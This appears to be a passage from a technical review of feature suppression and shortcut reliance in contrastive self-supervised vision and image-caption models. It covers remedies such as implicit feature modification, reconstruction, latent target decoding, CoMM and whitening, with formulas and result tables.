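| Reweighted by object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |

Suppressing either cue more than doubled the damage from the other. A similar pattern appeared in ImageNet, where many pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding such a watermark to every test picture lowered a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Retraining the network's last layer on pictures with altered textures made it somewhat less reliant on texture but slightly more likely to label watermarked pictures as cartons.

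Training without labels did not generally protect models from the watermark. With a ViT-B/16, MoCo v3 lost 16.0 points and the supervised network lost 6.7, but with a ResNet-50, MoCo v3 lost less than the supervised network. CLIP models lost only 4 to 5 points, but their accuracy on cartons rose by 12 points or more when the watermark was present. Many carton pictures in CLIP-style training data also have watermarks, so the watermark looks like another cue that models learned because it correlates with the subject.

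*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains the effect with a simple model in which a linear classifier adds the strengths of the cues that point to the right answer and subtracts the strengths of those that mislead. Suppose the real content has strength 3, the background 2 and a watermark 4. When the background helps and the watermark misleads, the total is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, and the answer is right. Training on pictures with random backgrounds removes the background's contribution, which had been cancelling part of the watermark's effect, so the total falls to 3 − 4 = −1 and the answer is wrong. But the worst case, when both mislead, improves from −3 to −1. The cars show the same pattern, with a smaller drop when both cues mislead but a larger drop for one of the cues misleading alone.

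Alavi also tested this on pictures of birds with both a misleading background and a watermark. Randomising the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. In another test with eight planted cues, removing four lowered accuracy by 42 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading.

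In the model, the cues are separate, so removing one doesn't change the strength of the others. This assumption is plausible for a background and a watermark. But compression, resizing and camera processing all alter fine pixel detail, so a layer or augmentation that dampens this detail weakens the traces of all three. The planted JPEG link supports this explanation, because it also made other traces easier to read.

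The two sets of tests also measure different things. Li and colleagues used images in which one cue misleads while another helps, which makes it possible to see when a helpful cue is lost. Stojnić and colleagues varied one trace at a time and did not measure reliance on backgrounds or watermarks. An encoder that became less sensitive to cameras could still have come to rely more on either.

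## Can a changed objective recover suppressed features?

Changing the loss can recover some of the features that contrastive training suppresses, and occasionally most of them. The largest gains come from methods that require the encoder to capture information the shortcut doesn't contain, such as the missing parts of an image or the meaning of a caption. Methods that only make the matching task harder have had smaller effects, and they can fail when the shortcut still solves it.

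### Lowering the partner's score

Robinson and colleagues found that a lower temperature or harder negatives improved the representation of shape and texture but worsened that of colour. To avoid this trade-off, they proposed implicit feature modification, which makes matching harder by altering the encoder's output vectors. For an anchor with vector $v$, it moves the partner's vector $v^+$ and each negative's vector $v_i^-$ by a distance of up to $\varepsilon$ in the direction that most increases the loss.

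The gradients give that direction. For the partner's vector the gradient is $(p-1)v/\tau$, as before, with $p$ the partner's probability. For negative $i$, with probability $p_i$, it is $p_i v/\tau$. Since $p-1$ is negative and $p_i$ is positive, the loss rises fastest when the partner moves along $-v$ and the negatives move along $+v$. These directions stay the same however far the vectors move, so the most damaging change is a full step:

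$$v^+ \to v^+ - \varepsilon v \qquad v_i^- \to v_i^- + \varepsilon v$$

The anchor has length one, so $v\cdot v=1$. The partner's score therefore falls from $s^+$ to $s^+-\varepsilon$, and each negative's score rises from $s_i^-$ to $s_i^-+\varepsilon$. The altered loss is

$$\ell_\varepsilon = -\log \frac{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{(s_i^-+\varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

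and training minimises the average of $\ell$ and $\ell_\varepsilon$. The extra computation is negligible.

In the earlier example with three candidates, the scores were 0.8 for the partner and 0.5 and 0.1 for the negatives. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ they become 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. At a temperature of 0.1, the partner's probability falls from 0.952 to 0.727 and the loss rises from 0.049 to 0.318, so the encoder can again learn from this anchor.

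Robinson and colleagues interpret the step along $v$ as removing the features that made the partner resemble the anchor. To illustrate, they found the photograph closest to each altered vector. For a picture of a car, a small step away from the anchor gave a different car with a similar colour and pose. A larger step changed the colour and pose, and the largest changed the type of vehicle too.

Shifting all the scores like this has the same effect as counting every negative $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$ times, or about 7.4 times in the example. With unlimited negatives, that only adds a constant to the loss, so encoders that minimised it while suppressing a feature still minimise it. The method must therefore work by changing which solution training reaches with a limited number of negatives.

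### What feature modification achieved

On the images that combine a colour, a shape and a texture, feature modification made all three easier to decode with a linear probe at each of three temperatures, averaged over three training runs. This is the best evidence for the method, because the other adjustments had only made one feature easier to decode while making another harder.

The gains on photographs were small. On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, MoCo v2's accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.1% with the best value of $\varepsilon$, and to 80.9% and 80.7% with two other values. On four other image collections, training on the altered loss alone gave about the same average accuracy as ordinary training (76.0% against 75.9%), and combining the two losses did better than using either alone.

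Robinson and colleagues also tried it on lung scans from a study of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. $R^2$ rose from 0.566 to 0.615 for predicting how much air a patient can blow out in one second, and from 0.661 to 0.691 for predicting the total volume a patient can exhale. Accuracy at grading breathlessness barely changed, from 50.4% to 50.6% at the best setting. The setting that was best for lung volume lowered one emphysema score from 81.8% to 80.6%. The researchers note that some improvements are not statistically significant. They did not identify a feature that ordinary training had suppressed in these scans, so the better predictions may have another cause.

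Wu and colleagues replace the contrastive loss altogether. Their Fisher contrastive learning treats each image in a batch as a class with two members, its two views. It then maximises a regularised version of

$$\operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_W^{-1}\Sigma_B\right)$$

where $\Sigma_W$ measures how much the vectors vary between views of one image and $\Sigma_B$ how much they vary between images. When the output directions are uncorrelated, this is the sum, over directions, of the variance between images divided by the variance within them. A new direction adds its own ratio even if another already identifies every image, whereas InfoNCE offers almost nothing more at that point. But a shortcut that is nearly identical in both views has a very high ratio, so an encoder short of room would still keep it first. Wu and colleagues prove bounds on how well a linear predictor can recover a selected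 set of features, under assumptions about their covariance. Their method beat SimCLR in simulations designed to cause suppression, but their leukaemia test, described earlier, was too small to settle much.

### Rebuilding the missing parts of a picture

An encoder that ignores the digit in a picture can match views by the background, but it can't redraw the digit. *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* uses this in a method called predictive contrastive learning. One branch of the network does ordinary contrastive training. The other hides several patches of the image, passes the rest through the same encoder, and trains a decoder to restore the whole picture. The total loss is

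$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} + 10\,\lVert D(E(M(x))) - x\rVert$$

where $M$ hides the patches, $E$ is the encoder and $D$ is the decoder, which is needed only during training. Li and colleagues got better results by training the restoring branch alone first and adding the contrastive branch later.

They tested it on the images of digits over photographs that Tian and colleagues had used, and on FairFace, a set of face photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers fitted to frozen encoders, except in the last row, where the whole network was trained on all the labels.

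| Training | Digit | Background | Age | Gender | Ethnicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimCLR | 14.9% | 47.3% | 43.9% | 78.1% | 61.7% |
| MoCo | 15.7% | 48.5% | 44.5% | 78.6% | 61.9% |
| BYOL | 15.5% | 49.0% | 44.3% | 78.6% | 62.3% |
| Predictive contrastive | 88.3% | 46.5% | 50.0% | 87.2% | 61.2% |
| Supervised, all labels | 93.0% | 54.5% | 54.8% | 91.9% | 68.8% |

Training the model to restore the picture recovered most of the digit accuracy and lowered background accuracy by one to three points. Doubling the size of SimCLR's representation left its digit accuracy at about 16%. BYOL did as badly as the contrastive methods, which is further evidence that its advantage with colour does not extend to every shared shortcut. On faces, restoration had smaller but similar effects, improving accuracy on age and gender and slightly reducing it on ethnicity.

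The gain is hard to explain because training had two phases. The encoder had probably learned a good deal about digits from restoring them before contrastive training began, so some of the gain may come from this head start and the rest from continuing to restore pictures. The suppression was easy to undo with enough labels. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the whole encoder on the digit labels, SimCLR reached 92.4% and their own method 93.3%.

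On ImageNet, the method outperformed MoCo only when some augmentations were removed. With SimCLR's full set of augmentations, it scored 71.0% and MoCo scored 71.1%. Without colour distortion, it scored 65.9% to MoCo's 60.4%, and with cropping alone, 64.1% to 59.0%. Image restoration without contrastive training scored at most 43.7%, so the representation's usefulness for object recognition still came mostly from the contrastive loss.

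Li and colleagues acknowledge that their encoder may keep information that later tasks don't need. For instance, an encoder trained to restore chest X-rays benefits from representing the hospital's metal tag as well as the lungs. The method therefore makes suppression less likely, but a later classifier can still rely on the tag.

### Decoding the meaning of a caption

This idea has to be adapted for captions, because a decoder that generates a caption word by word can predict much of it from the preceding words. After "a man riding a", for example, it can continue with little input from the encoder. It can therefore reproduce the caption fairly well from a vector that contains little information about it.

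Bleeker, Yates and de Rijke (2022), in *Reducing Predictive Feature Suppression in Resource-Constrained Contrastive Image-Caption Retrieval*, avoid this with latent target decoding. They use Sentence-BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, to turn each caption into a vector. A small decoder must predict that vector from the caption encoder's output. It predicts the whole vector at once, so it has no earlier words to rely on. Of the two encoders, only the caption encoder receives this extra training signal directly, but the image encoder has to match the caption encoder's output and should learn the recovered details from it.

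Simply adding the decoding loss to the contrastive one did not help in their experiments. They think that minimising it as far as possible interferes with matching. What worked was a limit:

$$\min \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{decoding}} \le \eta$$

Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} + \lambda(\mathcal{L}_{\text{decoding}}/\eta - 1)$. The weight $\lambda$ grows while the decoding loss is above $\eta$ and shrinks once it is below, so decoding no longer interferes with the matching task once the decoder's output is good enough. With this limit, models trained from scratch on Flickr30k or MS-COCO retrieved captions and images better than models trained with the contrastive loss alone. Decoding the words themselves did not produce this improvement.

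### The two remedies on planted codes

Bleeker and colleagues also compared feature modification and latent target decoding in their 2024 experiments, where each image shared a unique number code with its captions. The table gives recall sums, out of 600, on test pairs without codes. The arrows show the change from the ordinary loss to the remedy when the training pairs had codes. The ordinary loss has two slightly different scores because each remedy had its own set of training runs.

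| Model and dataset | No codes in training | Feature modification | Latent target decoding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.7 → 495.2 | 436.2 → 463.6 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 2.9 → 3.2 | 3.4 → 274.6 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 159.4 → 235.5 | 149.4 → 223.4 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.6 → 0.7 | 0.7 → 71.3 |

For CLIP on Flickr30k, feature modification recovered about 55% of the performance lost to the codes, and decoding recovered about a quarter. On MS-COCO, each recovered about a quarter. For VSE++, which was trained from scratch, feature modification recovered none of the loss, while decoding recovered two thirds of it on Flickr30k and a fifth on MS-COCO.

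The failure on VSE++ is expected from the formula. A unique code can separate the partner from every negative by a wide margin, so an encoder that reads only the code can also satisfy the harder loss. CLIP already represented the content when fine-tuning began, so the harder task may have preserved those features, whereas VSE++ had few to preserve. Decoding worked because Sentence-BERT's vector describes the sentence, and a number at the end of the caption gives no information about subjects such as boats or baseball.

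Knowledge brought in from a better language model can't account for most of the gain from decoding. When the training data had no codes, decoding improved VSE++ on Flickr30k by only 10.6 points, compared with 271 points when it did, and it made no difference for CLIP. The best setting for CLIP was the simple sum of the two losses, which qualifies the earlier advice about limits.

### Keeping what only one modality holds

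The remedies so far try to recover features that both views contain. A task may also depend on something that only one view shows, or on a combination of the two. One way to divide up the information is

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

where $R$ is what either modality reveals about the label $Y$, $U_1$ and $U_2$ are what only the first or only the second reveals, and $S$ appears only when someone sees both. Matching the modalities to each other can capture at most $R$ reliably.

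In 2023 Liang and colleagues proposed factorised contrastive learning to capture the information unique to each view as well as the information views share. As Bleeker and colleagues describe it, the method splits the representation into shared and unique information, and removes what the task doesn't need by minimising an upper bound on mutual information. Without labels to identify which unique information the task needs, the method uses augmentations and treats the information they preserve as relevant.

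CoMM, a later method by Dufumier and colleagues, also covers the last term. It makes two augmented copies of each pair of inputs, combines the modalities in each copy into a single vector, and trains the two vectors to match. If the label is the exclusive-or of one random bit in the image and another in the text, the encoders learn nothing from matching image with text. But two copies of the pair share both bits, which together determine the label. The modified score that Stuart and Wolf proposed in 2026 addresses the same gap when there are three or more modalities.

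These methods lose some of the filtering that captions provide. If a report never mentions the hospital's tag and the disease is clearly visible, matching X-rays with reports gives the encoder no reason to represent the tag. But two augmented copies of the same X-ray and report both show the tag, so CoMM's objective rewards the encoder for keeping it. Factorised contrastive learning has the same problem, because it treats a tag that survives cropping and recolouring as relevant unique information. An augmentation that hides the tag would solve this, but designing one requires knowing about the tag.

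### Latent prediction or reconstruction

Reconstruction carries a similar risk, and recent theory shows when it is serious. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares it with latent prediction, in which an encoder gives two views similar vectors while keeping its outputs uncorrelated. The paper solves both problems exactly for linear networks. In its model, each item has important and irrelevant features, and the encoder has only enough outputs for the important ones. The irrelevant features vary randomly between items but are the same in both views of an item, as a background would be.

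With enough data, supervised training learns to ignore such features regardless of the augmentations, because the labels show that the features are irrelevant. Neither self-supervised method can do this, no matter how much data it has, unless the augmentations disturb the irrelevant features by more than some minimum amount.

In the simplest case, an important feature has variance $s$ and augmentation adds variance $t$ to it. An irrelevant feature has variance $g$, and augmentation adds $\alpha^2$ times that. The encoder keeps the important feature if

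$$\text{latent prediction: } \alpha^2 > \frac{t}{s} \qquad \text{reconstruction: } \alpha^2 > \frac{g}{s}\left(1+\frac{t}{s}\right) - 1$$

Latent prediction favours the feature for which augmentation causes the smallest share of the variation. That share is $t/(s+t)$ for the important feature and $\alpha^2/(1+\alpha^2)$ for the irrelevant one, so the irrelevant feature's strength cancels out. In reconstruction its strength counts, because leaving out a strong feature causes a large error in the restored picture. With $s=1$ and $t=0.2$, the minimum values of $\alpha^2$ are:

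| Variance of the irrelevant feature | Latent prediction | Reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | None needed |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 11 |

Reconstruction is therefore the safer choice when irrelevant features are weak, and latent prediction is safer when they are strong. In this example, the crossover occurs when the two features are equally strong. Van Assel and colleagues recommend latent prediction for most real data because they consider strong irrelevant features common.

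This fits several results that otherwise seem to conflict. A masked autoencoder did badly on Waterbirds, where the background fills much of the image. Reconstructing images worked well for digits overlaid on photographs, where the digit is large and bright enough to noticeably affect the pixel error. A small shadow on a lung scan would contribute far less to that error, so the success with digits may not carry over to lung scans.

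Van Assel and colleagues also tested deep networks on ImageNet pictures with pixelation, random noise or blur. From the mildest to the most severe corruption, a masked autoencoder lost an average of 25.1% of its accuracy, while DINO lost 10.5% and BYOL 12.4%. The theory predicts the masked autoencoder's larger loss, but severe pixelation damages the object as well as adding irrelevant detail, and BYOL used a different kind of network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the mechanism. The theory also covers only irrelevant features that are unrelated to the label, not a background that helps to predict the label in training and misleads later.

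### Whitening before a linear probe

If the encoder already represents the useful feature, changing the classifier can be enough. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) do this without using group labels or knowing what the shortcut is.

Their starting point is that a linear probe prefers features with large variance. When a linear classifier can separate the training data and the penalty on its weights is small, training leads to the classifier with the smallest weights that still separates the classes by a fixed margin. A feature with a large spread needs only a small weight to do this. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the representation along direction $k$, and $v_k$ is how much the prediction changes when the input moves by one standard deviation along it, the size of the weights is

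$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

If the background has a variance of 25 and the bird a variance of 1, the penalty for relying on the bird is 25 times the penalty for relying equally on the background. Whitening rotates the representation into uncorrelated directions and rescales each to a variance of 1, which makes the two penalties equal.

Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned a network on each dataset, froze it and fitted a probe on data balanced by class but not by group. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points. It also helped significantly on CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender. Rescaling each output separately, without removing the correlations between them, scored 23.6 points lower than whitening on Waterbirds. Whitening gave similar gains over no preprocessing when the network was pretrained with DINO,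 a self-supervised method, before fine-tuning.

Whitening produced no significant gain on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "not" are the shortcut. It helps only if the shortcut has a larger variance than the useful feature, which may not be true of these words. Whitening can also do harm by enlarging directions that contain little except noise. Holstege and colleagues limit this by adjusting their variance estimates before rescaling. Because whitening enlarges low-variance directions, it could also partly undo a correction that shrinks the directions that hold camera traces.

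Whitening also improved Kirichenko and colleagues' balanced retraining on Waterbirds, so the two remedies for spurious reliance can work together. Neither remedies feature suppression. Whitening can make weakly represented information about the bird easier for a probe to use, but it can't restore information that the encoder has discarded.
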